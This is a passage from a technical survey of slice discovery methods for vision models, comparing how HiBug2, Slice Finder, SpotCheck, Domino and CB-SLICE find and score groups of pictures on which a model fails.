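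HiBug2's vocabulary for the same dataset includes "is partially occluded" and "limb visibility", and it describes a photograph of a van as "object visibility: fully visible". Occlusion can be a slice in HiBug2 because the researchers had expected it to cause errors. However, HiBug2 still cannot define a slice by a relation between two particular objects, such as a motorcycle hiding a car. The combination "motorcycle present, car partly hidden" also matches a car behind a bus while a motorcycle passes on the other side of the road.

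### How HiBug2 searches the combinations

A table with many columns has far too many combinations to check one at a time, so HiBug2 works through them level by level. It starts with single tags and drops any that apply to fewer than ten pictures. It then joins pairs of the remaining slices that differ in only one tag. For example, "night, wet road" and "night, car partly hidden" give "night, wet road, car partly hidden". HiBug2 again drops slices with fewer than ten pictures, and continues until the slices have as many tags as the user wants.

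This pruning can't lose a slice that is large enough, because adding a tag never adds pictures.

Error rates cannot be used to shorten the search in this way. If a search stopped at "motorcycle in the image" because its error rate is only moderately high, it would miss the hidden cars within that slice. HiBug2 therefore uses only size to decide where to stop and looks at performance afterwards. Chen and colleagues count a slice as an error slice if the model's score on it is at least 0.2 below its overall score.

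The search took less than a hundredth of the time needed to check every combination separately for slices with three tags, and about one five-hundredth for slices with four. It remained practical with 72 attributes, which would give about 7.5 million possible three-tag combinations if each attribute had five tags.

HiBug2 is fast enough to find narrow slices, and it finds many of them. Chen and colleagues looked for error slices with three tags in KITTI, a dataset of street scenes. They found 4,808 for the detector YOLOv8 in only 2,481 photographs, and between 2,014 and 2,918 for each of three other detectors. For a classifier of five kinds of bear, they found 1,086. The slices clearly overlap a lot, so an engineer can't treat each one as a separate problem.

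HiBug2 tries to limit unnecessary tags by removing a slice if the model does better on it than on a parent, which is the same slice with one tag fewer. But this rule lets many irrelevant tags through, because when an irrelevant tag divides a slice in two, the model is likely to do slightly worse on one of the parts. Suppose a detector misses 8 of the 12 red cars behind a motorcycle and 7 of the 13 cars of other colours. A difference of this size arises easily by chance, so colour may well have nothing to do with the errors. HiBug2 would still keep "red car behind a motorcycle", because its error rate is 67%, compared with 60% for all 25 cars behind a motorcycle.

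Chen and colleagues tested whether their slices are separate faults. They took the slice of white, sitting teddy bears and trained the bear classifier further on 20 new pictures of this kind. Accuracy on the slice rose from 50.0% to 87.5%. On error slices with only one of the two tags, "white" or "sitting", it rose from 84.0% to 86.2%. On error slices with neither tag, it fell from 82.9% to 79.1%, which they attribute to overfitting. They conclude that slices with different tags are not necessarily distinct bugs, but the gain on the related slices was only about two points in a single experiment.

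The slices are useful for choosing new training data. Chen and colleagues picked extra pictures from HiBug2's worst slices, from HiBug's worst slices, or at random, and trained three models on them.

| Task | Extra pictures | Before | Random | HiBug | HiBug2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying bears (accuracy) | 500 | 0.780 | 0.817 | 0.832 | 0.839 |
| Locating people's joints (average precision) | 1,241 | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.831 | 0.839 |
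| Detecting cars and pedestrians (mean average precision) | 500 | 0.651 | 0.655 | 0.673 | 0.683 |

HiBug2 came first in all three tasks. Its advantage over random pictures was largest for the detector, where random pictures hardly helped. But the comparison with HiBug doesn't isolate the effect of narrow slices, because the two methods differ in their vocabulary as well as in how they search. The gain also doesn't show that every slice is real. If half of them were accidents of the sample, pictures from the other half could still account for it.

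### Combinations outrun the pictures

Suppose that a table has ten attributes with five possible values each. There are 50 single values. There are 45 ways to choose two attributes and 25 ways to fill them, which makes 1,125 pairs. For three attributes, the numbers are 120 and 125, which makes 15,000 triples. In general, n attributes with v values each give

C(n, k) × vᵏ

slices of length k, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attributes out of n.

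Each added value increases the number of slices but makes each slice five times smaller. If 1,000 pictures are spread evenly over all the values, a triple holds eight of them. The table below shows how both changes affect the evidence. The fourth column gives the 95% Wilson confidence interval for a slice in which the model fails on 37.5% of the pictures, or three out of eight. The last column assumes that there are no real error slices and that an analyst tests every slice at the 5% level.

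| Values combined | Possible slices | Pictures in each | Interval around 37.5% | False alarms expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 200 | 31% to 44% | 2 or 3 |
| 2 | 1,125 | 40 | 24% to 53% | 56 |
| 3 | 15,000 | 8 | 14% to 69% | 750 |

A triple with three errors in eight pictures could have a true error rate close to the average or far above it. The figure of 750 false alarms is a slight overestimate, because a slice of eight pictures can have only a whole number of errors. If the model fails on 10% of pictures everywhere, the chance of three or more errors in eight is 3.8%, which gives about 570 false alarms among the triples. Sorting these slices by error rate will put a long list of specific, readable descriptions at the top that reflect only chance.

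A minimum size gets rid of the smallest slices. With evenly spread values, it also sets the maximum length. A dataset of N pictures can fill slices of length k with at least M pictures each only if

N / vᵏ ≥ M

With 1,000 pictures, five values and a minimum of ten, k can be at most 2. All 15,000 triples fall below the minimum, even if the user asked for slices of length three. With 10,000 pictures, k can be as high as 4. An engineer who wants narrower slices may therefore gain more from collecting more test pictures than from changing the search.

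Some combinations of values are much more common than others. "Day, dry road, car fully visible" may describe hundreds of pictures, and "night, snow, car partly hidden" only two or three. A minimum size removes rare conditions first, and a model often does badly on these because it saw few of them in training. HiBug2, by Chen and colleagues, partly addresses this by predicting weaknesses that the test set doesn't show. It takes a known error slice and replaces one tag with the most similar tag of the same attribute, measured by CLIP's text embeddings. Performance on the predicted slices was 7.6% lower than overall for the bear classifier, 34.5% lower for the model that locates joints, and 64.6% lower for the detector.

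A minimum of ten pictures per slice is also low. The bear classifier in HiBug2's user study had an accuracy of 71.2%. A model with that accuracy gets five or more of ten random pictures wrong about 13% of the time, and five errors are enough to put a ten-picture slice 0.2 below the overall accuracy. Larger slices reach that gap by chance less often, so we can't infer that 13% of HiBug2's slices are spurious. But HiBug2 filters slices by size and performance gap and doesn't test for significance, so some of its 1,086 bear slices are probably due to chance.

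Chen and colleagues report that the worst tenth of the slices overlapped by 86% on average among the four detectors, compared with 31% among three bear classifiers. They take the 86% overlap as a sign that some scenes are inherently difficult. It is weaker evidence that the tags describe the difficulty, because all four detectors were tested on the same photographs. A slice that happens to contain several hard photographs will score badly for every detector, whatever its tags are.

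### Support, redundancy and repeated tests

Methods for finding weak slices in ordinary tables faced these problems before anyone applied them to images. One such method, DivExplorer (Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis, 2021), uses frequent itemset mining, which finds combinations that occur often, as Xu and colleagues describe it. The user sets a minimum support, the share of rows that a combination must cover. DivExplorer then measures each combination's divergence, the difference between its error metric and the overall average.

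VCR adopts both ideas but also allows absences, such as "road absent". Most concepts are missing from most pictures, so "sea present, carrot absent" is nearly the same slice as "sea present". With 500 concepts, each present or absent, there are about 166 million possible combinations of three. In a test on 100,000 rows, DivExplorer took more than an hour with 75 concepts, while VCR finished within ten seconds with 200.

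VCR gains this speed by restricting absences in two ways. First, it accepts an absence only if the absence removes enough rows. If 400 of 1,000 boxes near the sea also have a boat nearby, "boat absent" removes 400 rows and may be informative, while "carrot absent" removes hardly any. Second, it allows only one absence per slice, which keeps descriptions short but prevents VCR from reporting a failure that needs two missing parts, such as cars with neither wheels nor headlights in view.

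To remove near-duplicates, VCR goes through its slices from worst to best and keeps a slice only if a large enough share of its boxes, half by default, is not in the slices already kept. In the test on COCO, this step raised the score for planted slices of surroundings from 69% to 79%. The rule doesn't favour broad slices over narrow ones. If the table had a column for cars behind a motorcycle, VCR would list these 25 cars first, and it would also keep "motorcycle in the image", since 75 of the 100 cars there are new.

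Slice Finder, by contrast, has a built-in preference for broad slices. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, designed it for tables such as census records. They want slices that are large enough to matter for the model's overall quality and short enough to understand at a glance. A slice must pass two tests. One is Welch's t-test, which checks whether the average loss in the slice is higher than in the rest of the data by more than chance would explain. The other is a minimum effect size,

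φ = √2 × (mean loss in the slice − mean loss in the rest) / √(variance in the slice + variance in the rest)

By a common rule of thumb, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The significance test alone isn't enough, because even a trivial difference can be statistically significant in a very large slice.

Slice Finder starts with single conditions and adds another only to slices that have not passed. It does not subdivide a slice it has already reported. Chung and colleagues argue that the resulting slices would be smaller and harder to interpret.

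The minimum effect size, which the user sets with a slider, therefore controls granularity, and raising it can produce narrower slices. Suppose that Slice Finder searches the motorcycle example and counts each miss as a loss of 1 and each hit as 0. The effect size is 0.32 for "motorcycle in the image" and 1.28 for the 25 cars behind a motorcycle. With the minimum at 0.3, Slice Finder reports the broad slice and stops. With the minimum at 0.4, the broad slice falls short, so the search continues and can find the narrow one. If the table has a column for partly hidden cars and that slice meets the minimum on its own, Slice Finder reports "car partly hidden" without mentioning motorcycles, which may be the best answer.

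The preference is strong in the census results of Chung and colleagues, who trained a model to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, using records of 30,000 people. The first five slices each had a single condition. The largest was "married", with 14,065 people, nearly half of the dataset. They also tried a decision tree, which splits the data repeatedly and can't return overlapping slices. Its first slice was also "married", so it had to find the others among unmarried people. One of these had four conditions and contained seven people, and another contained five. It isn't obvious that either the largest or the smallest slice is useful, since "married" probably covers several kinds of error and five people are too few to tell.

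Chung and colleagues also deal with repeated tests. A single test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in 20, but with eight independent tests the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Testing every slice of up to three values in the table above takes 16,175 tests, so each slice must pass at a level of about 3 in a million. If the model fails on 10% of pictures overall, a slice of eight pictures needs seven errors to pass, and a slice of 40 needs 16.

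Such a strict level makes most triples impossible to confirm, but a narrow slice can still pass where a broad one fails. In the motorcycle example, the chance of 20 or more misses among 100 randomly chosen cars is about 2 in 1,000, so "motorcycle in the image" would fail. The chance of 15 or more misses among 25 is about one in a billion, so the narrow slice, where the errors are concentrated, would pass easily.

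Chung and colleagues consider the Bonferroni correction too conservative when there are many slices. It also requires the number of tests in advance, which can't be known if the user can ask for more slices at any time. Slice Finder uses α-investing instead. It starts with a set amount of permitted error, uses some of it on each test, and regains some whenever a slice passes. In the long run, this keeps the expected number of false discoveries below a chosen fraction of the expected number of all discoveries.

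Slice Finder risks the whole budget on each test because it assumes that the early slices are likely to be real. It tests the slices with the fewest conditions first and, among these, starts with the largest. It therefore works best when the important failures are broad. If the first few broad slices turn out to be ordinary, little of the budget may be left for the narrow ones.

### When the tags are wrong

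All of these calculations assume that the table is correct. In HiBug2 the tags come from GPT, which makes mistakes. Chen and colleagues argue that these mistakes matter little, because a few misplaced pictures don't change the average performance of a slice. That is true of large slices, but in a slice of ten pictures, two misplaced ones are a fifth of the data.

Tagging errors do even more damage when the property is rare. Suppose a program tags which of the 1,000 cars are behind a motorcycle. It recognises 90% of the 25 that are, and wrongly tags 5% of the 975 that are not. Although it is right about 95% of the cars, the slice now contains about 22 cars that belong there and 49 that don't. If the wrong tags fall at random, the mixing formula gives the slice an error rate of 25% instead of 60%, just short of a threshold of 15 points above the average. The slice is easily large enough to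 find, but it is missed because the program wrongly tagged a small share of the many ordinary cars. Collecting more pictures won't help, since the number of wrongly tagged cars will grow in proportion.

Wrong tags may also be more common on objects that are hard to detect. A blurred, distant car is difficult for the detector, and GPT may be more likely to tag it "partly hidden" for the same reason. The slice "car partly hidden" would then have a high error rate even if the detector handles occlusion well. The wrong tags would create a slice instead of concealing one, and a significance test can't detect this because the errors in the slice are real.

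*What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) treats accuracy as the user's choice. It introduces SemSlicer, which turns a user's description of a slice into instructions for a model that then sorts the data. More accurate sorting makes the slices more reliable but may need more computing, time or human effort. Someone exploring a model interactively may prefer quick results, while a formal evaluation can take longer. Checking the tags by hand is often practical for a narrow slice. Looking through the 71 cars in the example would take a few minutes and would show that more than two thirds are not behind a motorcycle.

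## How slices are scored, and which granularity each score rewards

Inspecting a slice by hand can show whether its description fits. To compare whole methods, researchers need known failures, so they plant some in the data or ask people to annotate them. These are called ground-truth slices, and a score measures how well the discovered slices match them. The common scores define a good match differently. One hardly depends on slice size, while others favour small slices or large ones.

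### The scores and their formulas

Precision@10, which Eyuboglu and colleagues proposed, is the most common score. It depends only on the ten members that a method ranks as most typical of a slice. For a ground-truth slice i and a discovered slice j,

P₁₀(i, j) = (how many of the ten most typical members of j belong to i) / 10

Each ground-truth slice is paired with the discovered slice that gives the highest P₁₀, and Precision@10 is the average of these highest values.

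Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, also report matched ground-truth group frequency (MGF). It keeps the same pairs but counts every member of the discovered slice:

MGF = average over i of (members of the paired slice that belong to i) / (all members of the paired slice)

The denominator is the size of the discovered slice, so MGF stays high even if the slice contains only a small part of the failure.

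Homogeneity and completeness are older measures for any clustering. Let C be the true group of a picture, K the slice a method puts it in, and H the entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. In their usual form,

homogeneity = 1 − H(C | K) / H(C)

completeness = 1 − H(K | C) / H(K)

Homogeneity is 1 when every slice is pure, because the slice then determines the group. Completeness is 1 when each group falls within a single slice. If there is only one slice, H(K) is zero and completeness is defined as 1.

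Plumb and colleagues use two rates in SpotCheck, their test for slice discovery methods. They call the planted slices blind spots. A discovered slice belongs to a blind spot if at least 80% of its members lie in it. A method has found the blind spot if all the slices that belong to it, taken together, contain at least 80% of its pictures. Then

discovery rate = blind spots found / all blind spots

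false discovery rate = discovered slices that belong to no blind spot / all discovered slices

They calculate the false discovery rate only when a method finds at least one blind spot, and only over the part of its ranked list that it needed to reach its discovery rate.

### One failure group, merged or split

In a hypothetical test set of 200 pictures, 100 show cars behind a motorcycle and form the ground-truth slice. A coarse method puts all 200 pictures in one slice. A fine method divides the ground-truth slice into five pure slices of 20, one for each street, and puts the other 100 pictures in a sixth slice.

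| Score | Merged: one slice of 200 | Split: five slices of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision@10, at best | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MGF | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Homogeneity | 0 | 1.00 |
| Completeness | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| Discovery rate, both thresholds at 80% | 0 | 1.00 |
| Discovery rate, both thresholds at 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| False discovery rate, thresholds at 80% | not calculated | 0 |

The coarse method gets a perfect precision@10 if the ten most typical members of its slice all happen to be hidden cars, regardless of what the other 190 are. The fine method gets a perfect score under any ranking. The split scores better on MGF and the merger scores better on completeness, so reporting only one of these metrics favors one granularity.

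The discovery rate doesn't penalise the split, because the five slices together cover the failure. The merged slice is half right, so it counts as a complete success at a threshold of 50% but doesn't count at all at 80%.

Completeness is computed over the whole clustering, so for a rare failure it depends mostly on pictures unrelated to that failure. Suppose the test set has another 800 ordinary pictures. The coarse method gives them a separate slice, and the fine method adds them to the slice with the other 100. Completeness is now 0.37 for the coarse method and 0.67 for the fine one. Both methods group the hidden cars as before, but the coarse method has also divided the ordinary pictures, which far outnumber the hidden cars.

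Precision@10 has a different weakness. It takes the best match among all discovered slices, so it rises with the number of slices. If a failure makes up 10% of the pictures and a method forms its slices at random, the expected score is 0.10 with one slice, about 0.30 with 20 and about 0.50 with 1,000. A search that returns thousands of tag combinations gets part of its score just from returning so many.

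When a slice has fewer than ten members, Zhang and colleagues divide by its actual size, so a slice of two correct pictures scores 1.00. Konforti and colleagues had to change HiBug2 before scoring it, because running it on each class separately produced slices too small for Precision@10 to be meaningful.

### Whether small pure slices deserve the higher score

Konforti and colleagues accept that MGF may favour several small slices over a few large ones, and they think it should, because a broad ground-truth slice can combine distinct failures. For example, among the blond men in CelebA, young men and men with rosy cheeks may be separate groups that the model has seen too rarely. Completeness is highest when all blond men are in one slice, so it rewards a method for leaving these groups unseparated.

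There is some direct evidence that known slices can be too broad. Other researchers had found that a classifier relied on hands holding the fish to recognise a tench, which suggests that it fails on tench without people. Plumb and colleagues looked at the classifier's embedding and suspected a narrower problem. In new pictures from a web search, the classifier recognised 40 of 40 tench in people's hands, 39 of 40 in nets and 35 of 40 underwater. The slice "tench without people" had grouped the underwater pictures, which had most of the errors, with the pictures of nets, which had only one. Five errors are not many, but the pictures were new, so the result doesn't depend on how the first group of errors was selected.

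MGF doesn't distinguish a useful split like this from a useless one. In the example, the fine method divided the hidden cars by street, which may have nothing to do with the errors, and its MGF was still 1.00. A random division would have scored the same. The defence of small slices is reasonable, but a high MGF is not evidence that the slices correspond to separate causes. Testing that requires comparing the error rates of the parts on new pictures, as with the tench.

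Many small slices also take longer to review than a few large ones. On a set of detection errors that Zhang and colleagues assembled, HiBug2 returned 3,666 slices, while their own method returned 102. Konforti and colleagues themselves write that analysing every slice is often impractical, and their ranking penalises very small ones. An engineer who opens only the first of the five slices in the example sees 20 hidden cars on one street. She may think the problem is a fifth of its actual size and look for its cause in the street.

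Plumb and colleagues give a real example of this mistake. In some of the published examples for Domino, the planted failures were on people with glasses, people with brown hair and smiling people. Domino returned men with glasses, women with brown hair and smiling women. Precision was perfect because every picture belonged to the right ground-truth slice, but a reader could easily conclude that the model had a gender bias.

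As a compromise, their discovery rate requires each slice to be fairly pure but lets several slices cover a failure together, since a reader who sees both "zebras with people" and "zebras without people" can combine them. They report that some methods would not work on SpotCheck without this allowance. It can also be necessary with photographs. In one embedding, cats wearing ties were far from the other pictures of ties without people, so a clustering method would probably return them separately. But the discovery rate gives the method credit even though the reader still has to combine the slices. In SpotCheck, a limit of ten slices per method keeps that task manageable. It also limits splitting, because ten slices that each hold a twentieth of a blind spot cover only half of it.

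Zhang and colleagues avoid measuring recall for slices because people can describe the same errors at different levels of detail. Predicted and true slices may therefore split or merge, and often have no one-to-one match, so recall depends on the matching rule. In the example, the fine method's recall is 20% if only its best slice counts and 100% if all five count. The objection is sound, but Precision@10 alone doesn't show whether a method found most of a failure or only ten pictures of it. Zhang and colleagues partly make up for this by checking separately whether the written descriptions cover the known failures.

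Two different sets of slices can be equally correct. Suppose a detector fails whenever it is night or a motorcycle hides the car. One person could list the failures as "night" and "hidden by day", and another as "hidden" and "night, not hidden". Both lists cover the same pictures. But if the four combinations of light and occlusion are equally common, the second list has a discovery rate of zero when judged against the first, because half of "hidden" falls in each slice of the first list and "night, not hidden" covers only half of "night". Plumb and colleagues noticed this problem and excluded such sets from SpotCheck by requiring any two blind spots to have different values for at least two of the same features, a condition that real failures may not meet.

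### SpotCheck: blind spots in artificial pictures

A network trained on photographs has unknown failures as well as any that researchers plant. A method that finds an unknown failure will be marked wrong if the scorer knows only the planted ones. In SpotCheck, Plumb and colleagues avoid this by generating the images themselves. Each image has a white or grey background, sometimes speckled, and may contain squares, rectangles, circles and text. The objects vary in size, colour (blue or orange) and texture (solid or striped). The researchers train a small network, ResNet-18, to predict whether an image contains a square.

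A blind spot is a combination of features, such as a speckled background, an orange striped square and text. During training, every picture with this combination has the wrong label, so the network learns to misclassify them. The test pictures have correct labels. Plumb and colleagues checked that each network correctly classified 99% of pictures outside its blind spots and almost none inside them, which rules out other large failures.

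Such failures are more extreme than most real ones. Milder ways of creating them often didn't work. The network learned all its intended blind spots in 36 of 50 trials when half of the labels were wrong, but in only five when 30% were wrong. Leaving the pictures out of the training set never produced them. The methods in SpotCheck therefore have to find failures with an error rate near 100%, whereas the error rate for the hidden cars in the earlier motorcycle example was 60%.

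The main test had 100 combinations of dataset, network and blind spots. Each dataset varied in six to eight features, and each network had one to three blind spots with five to seven features each. The test compared Spotlight, Domino, PlaneSpot and Barlow. PlaneSpot clusters a two-dimensional map of the network's activations, and Barlow fits a decision tree to the features of a network trained to resist adversarial changes to its input.

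| Method | Discovery rate | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 |

When a network had more blind spots, all four methods found a smaller share of them and had higher false discovery rates. Slices that were too broad caused much of this decline. On average, between 33% (Spotlight) and 57% (PlaneSpot) of the pictures in a missed blind spot were in a slice that combined several blind spots. Plumb and colleagues looked at the ten PlaneSpot cases where this was most common. In eight of them, the clustering had merged blind spots that were clearly separate in the two-dimensional embedding.

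Except for Spotlight, the methods also did worse on blind spots with more features. Narrow descriptions may be harder to find, or the methods may have had too few examples, and SpotCheck can't separate these explanations. Each feature takes one of two values at random, so adding a feature to a blind spot roughly halves the number of pictures in it. A blind spot with seven features has about a quarter as many pictures as one with five.

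The methods' settings mattered about as much as the choice of method. Plumb and colleagues tuned one setting of each method on 20 separate combinations:

| Method | Setting | Values tried | Discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | Minimum size of the region | 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 4% | 0.49, 0.88, 0.88, 0.48 |
| Domino | Weight γ on labels and predictions | 5, 10, 15, 20 | 0.48, 0.72, 0.70, 0.60 |
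| PlaneSpot | Weight on confidence | 0, 0.025, 0.05, 0.1 | 0.57, 0.95, 0.88, 0.87 |
| Barlow | Maximum depth of the tree | 3, 6, 9, 11 | 0.07, 0.27, 0.43, 0.48 |

Spotlight's results depend most directly on granularity. A minimum region size of 0.5% probably gives regions that cover too little of a blind spot, and 4% is too large for the smaller blind spots. Settings of 1% and 2% give the same average result, but Plumb and colleagues found that they performed very differently on blind spots with five, six and seven features. They conclude that there may be no single best setting for a network whose failures differ in size. Choosing a setting is even harder in practice, because an engineer has no known blind spots to tune it on.

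Every method was also less likely to find a blind spot that depended on whether the square was above or below the middle of the picture. The kind of feature defining a blind spot mattered less for PlaneSpot and Spotlight, which use the network's own activations, than for Domino and Barlow, which use representations from other networks. When Domino received the network's activations instead of CLIP embeddings, its discovery rate rose from 0.64 to 0.80.

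The result for position is a bad sign for occlusion, which also depends on where objects are. SpotCheck can't test occlusion because it never lets two objects overlap.

*Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* later used SpotCheck with a subset of the features. The paper reports a discovery rate of 0.91 for InfEmbed and 0.85 for PlaneSpot, a difference smaller than the stated uncertainty of 0.09. InfEmbed also has a higher false discovery rate, 0.15 against 0.07. The rates for Barlow, Spotlight and Domino are identical to those in the original test even though the features differ, so they may have been copied from it. If so, InfEmbed and these three methods were not evaluated on the same test.

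### The same questions with photographs

Plumb and colleagues repeated the experiment with photographs from COCO. The network had to detect whether a picture contained an animal, a vehicle or a piece of furniture. A broad blind spot covered pictures of one object, such as zebras, and a narrow one combined an object with the presence or absence of another, such as "elephants with people" or "bicycles without a backpack". They again mislabelled the pictures in these blind spots during training.

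Networks didn't always learn the intended failure from photographs, so the researchers kept a case only if recall was at least 20 percentage points lower inside each blind spot than outside. That left 65 of 90 cases. Because the task was harder, they also lowered both thresholds from the 80% used in the artificial test to 50%. Even with the looser thresholds, PlaneSpot found only 48% of the blind spots, Domino 38%, Spotlight 14% and Barlow 9%.

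The 65 cases weren't suitable for testing number and specificity separately, because networks with several planted blind spots were less likely to learn the narrow ones. Narrow blind spots made up 54% of those learned in networks with one blind spot and 40% in networks with three. So Plumb and colleagues made two more sets, one with only broad blind spots and one with a single blind spot per network. As in SpotCheck, methods generally found a smaller share of the blind spots when there were more of them, and found narrow ones less often than broad ones. Narrow blind spots usually have fewer pictures, so size may partly explain the second result.

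Domino did better than PlaneSpot when a network had a single broad blind spot but worse when the network had several. A benchmark that plants one broad blind spot per network would therefore have ranked Domino first. There is no false discovery rate for the photographs because a slice that matches no planted blind spot may still be a real weakness of the network.

### One metric name, different tests

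Zhang and colleagues report a Precision@10 of 1.00 for Domino on Waterbirds, but Konforti and colleagues report 0.53 for it on an ordinary network, averaged over five runs. The scores differ even though both papers look for the same two error slices, waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, and their formulas for counting the top ten agree.

The tests behind the numbers differ, as far as the papers describe them. Zhang and colleagues took the results of rival methods from earlier papers, and do not give the mix of test pictures or the number of slices behind Domino's 1.00. Konforti and colleagues ran Domino themselves, on a new validation set drawn from the combined official validation and test pictures to match the mix of the training set. Of its 3,696 pictures, 44 show waterbirds on land and 155 show landbirds on water. They tried from 2 to 20 slices and chose four based on the Silhouette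 score.

Neither paper explains the gap, but the mix of pictures is a likely cause. The official test set has balanced backgrounds, so ten waterbirds picked at random would include about five on land. Ten picked from the resampled set would usually include one or none. If the 1.00 comes from the official test set, Domino had a much easier task.

The number of slices probably also matters. Dividing 3,696 pictures into four slices puts an average of 924 in each. If one slice of that size contained all 155 landbirds on water and another all 44 waterbirds on land, MGF would still be only 0.11. Domino's MGF was 0.05. On average, about half of a slice's most typical members belonged to the right group, but 95% of the whole slice came from outside that group, much as in the merged slice of the invented example. Domino's default of 25 slices would have allowed smaller groups, though it may not have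 found the right ones.

The score also depends on the network. Domino's score fell to 0.42 when Konforti and colleagues replaced their ResNet-18 with DenseNet-121, another standard network. The two scores varied by 0.09 and 0.06 between runs, so some of the fall may be chance.

Scores also depend on whether a method groups all the pictures or only the errors. In the resampled Waterbirds set, the two error slices make up 5% of the pictures but about 44% of the ordinary network's errors, judging by the accuracies given for it. A method that receives only the errors, like the one Konforti and colleagues propose, can therefore reach a much higher MGF without being better at separating failures. The difference between its MGF and Domino's reflects this advantage as well as how well each method groups.

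Even on the same benchmark, dcbench, published results differ on which type of slice Domino finds more easily. In Yu and colleagues' results, it did better on rare slices (53%) than on planted correlations (36%), but *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* reports 40% on rare slices and 45% on planted correlations for natural images. The two comparisons may have used different cases, since one had 886 and the other 1,235 across photographs, medical images and medical time series.

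## Concept bottleneck models: grouping errors by the model's own mistaken concepts

HiBug2 and VCR describe what a picture contains, so a slice such as "night, wet road" lets an engineer see where a model fails. They don't record whether the model recognised the night or the wet road. A concept bottleneck model shows this because it predicts named concepts before it predicts a class. CB-SLICE, which Konforti and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, groups a model's errors by these concept predictions.

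### Concepts first, class second

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older design with two parts. A concept encoder g turns a picture x into concept predictions ĉ, such as 0.9 for "black wing". A label predictor f then turns the concepts into a class ŷ:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

The label predictor does not receive the image. One test case was CUB, which has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species and 112 concepts for properties such as wing colour and beak shape.

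In sequential training, the encoder learns the concepts, and then the label predictor learns to predict the class from the encoder's concept predictions. Joint training adjusts both parts at once, so the encoder may distort a concept if this improves class prediction. On CUB, the joint model misclassified 19.9% of the birds and the sequential model 24.3%, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network.

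Intervening on a concept means overwriting the model's prediction for it and running the label predictor again. Suppose a model mistakes a sparrow for a gull and gives "medium size" a probability of 0.9. If someone sets that value to 0 and the answer changes to "sparrow", the error depended on the predicted size. Koh and colleagues stress that this is a fact about the model, not about birds.

### How CB-SLICE forms and ranks slices

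CB-SLICE starts with the validation pictures that the model misclassifies and ignores the rest. It first selects "error-prone" concepts, using a score from Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*. They designed the score to help experts decide which concepts to check first. For concept i, the expected change in prediction is

Tᵢ = (1 − ĉᵢ) × D(ŷ with ĉᵢ = 0 ‖ ŷ) + ĉᵢ × D(ŷ with ĉᵢ = 1 ‖ ŷ)

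D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of class probabilities are the same and grows as they become more different. For each true class, CB-SLICE averages Tᵢ over the misclassified pictures and keeps the ten highest-scoring concepts.

The score measures a concept's influence rather than its error, because the formula doesn't include the concept's true value. The score can be low for a concept that the model gets badly wrong. Konforti and colleagues train their label predictor on yes-or-no values, and if the score uses the same rounding, one of its two terms is always zero. Suppose the model gives "medium size" a probability of 0.7 for a small landbird, and as a result predicts an 80% probability that it is a waterbird. If correcting the size would lower this to 30%, D is 0.58 and T is 0.3 × 0.58, or 0.17. With a probability of 0.95 for "medium size", T falls to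 0.03, although the model is more wrong and the correction would help just as much. Shin and colleagues had to weight by the model's own probabilities because the true value isn't known until an expert checks it. CB-SLICE has the true concept labels and could have used them here.

The selection is still useful. On Waterbirds, slices built from the selected concepts scored higher on both Precision@10 and MGF than slices built from all the concepts.

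CB-SLICE then converts each selected concept's probability to a logit, ln(ĉ / (1 − ĉ)), which spreads out values near 0 and 1. It fits a Gaussian mixture to the logits by minimising a combined loss:

L = L_GMM + λ(L_true + L_pred)

L_GMM is low when the slices fit the logits well. For the other two terms, simple classifiers predict a picture's concepts from its slice membership alone. L_true is their loss on the true concepts, and L_pred is their loss on the concepts the vision model predicted. The members of a good slice therefore share both their true and their predicted concepts. For example, a small landbird that the model classifies as medium-sized may have similar logits to a landbird that is medium-sized, but L_true is lower when the two are in different slices.

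To name a slice, CB-SLICE overwrites one concept at a time and measures how much a picture's slice membership changes. The calculation is the same as for Tᵢ, with slice probabilities in place of class probabilities. The concepts with the largest average effect become the slice's keywords, each marked as present or absent and as correctly or wrongly predicted. These concepts most affect whether a picture belongs to the slice, but they may not be the ones that caused the misclassification.

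Finally, CB-SLICE ranks the slices by informativeness:

SI = ρ × ½ × (MC + (1 + SC) / 2)

MC is 1 if every member gets the same wrong class and 0 if the wrong answers are spread evenly over all classes. SC is the average cosine similarity between the members' logits and the centre of the slice. The factor ρ = 1 − exp(−N/τ), where N is the slice's size and τ is a value the user sets, lowers the score of small slices. A slice with τ members keeps 63% of its score, and one with 3τ members keeps 95%.

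With only two classes, MC does little to discourage broad slices. Every misclassified landbird must have been labeled a waterbird, so a slice containing all of them has an MC of 1.

### What the scores compare

Konforti and colleagues tested CB-SLICE on four datasets, each with two known error slices. For Waterbirds, they added four background concepts, such as "lake", to the 112 bird concepts. In CelebA, the model predicts a person's sex, and the known slices are blond men and women with heavy makeup. In MetaShift, most cats are indoors and most dogs are outdoors, and the known slices are outdoor cats and indoor dogs. In MNIST-Sum, the model adds two handwritten digits from 0 to 3. Most pairs of ones are red and pairs of twos are rare, so the known slices are pairs of twos and pairs of ones that aren't red.

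The table gives averages over five runs, with Precision@10 first and MGF second. The last column, calculated from the published accuracies, gives the expected value of both scores if the model's errors were grouped only by true class and ten were picked at random from each group.

| Dataset and training | CB-SLICE | Domino | HiBug2 | Errors sorted by class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, sequential | 0.78 / 0.70 | 0.72 / 0.17 | 0.20 / 0.25 | 0.59 |
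| Waterbirds, joint | 0.83 / 0.76 | 0.62 / 0.24 | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.54 |
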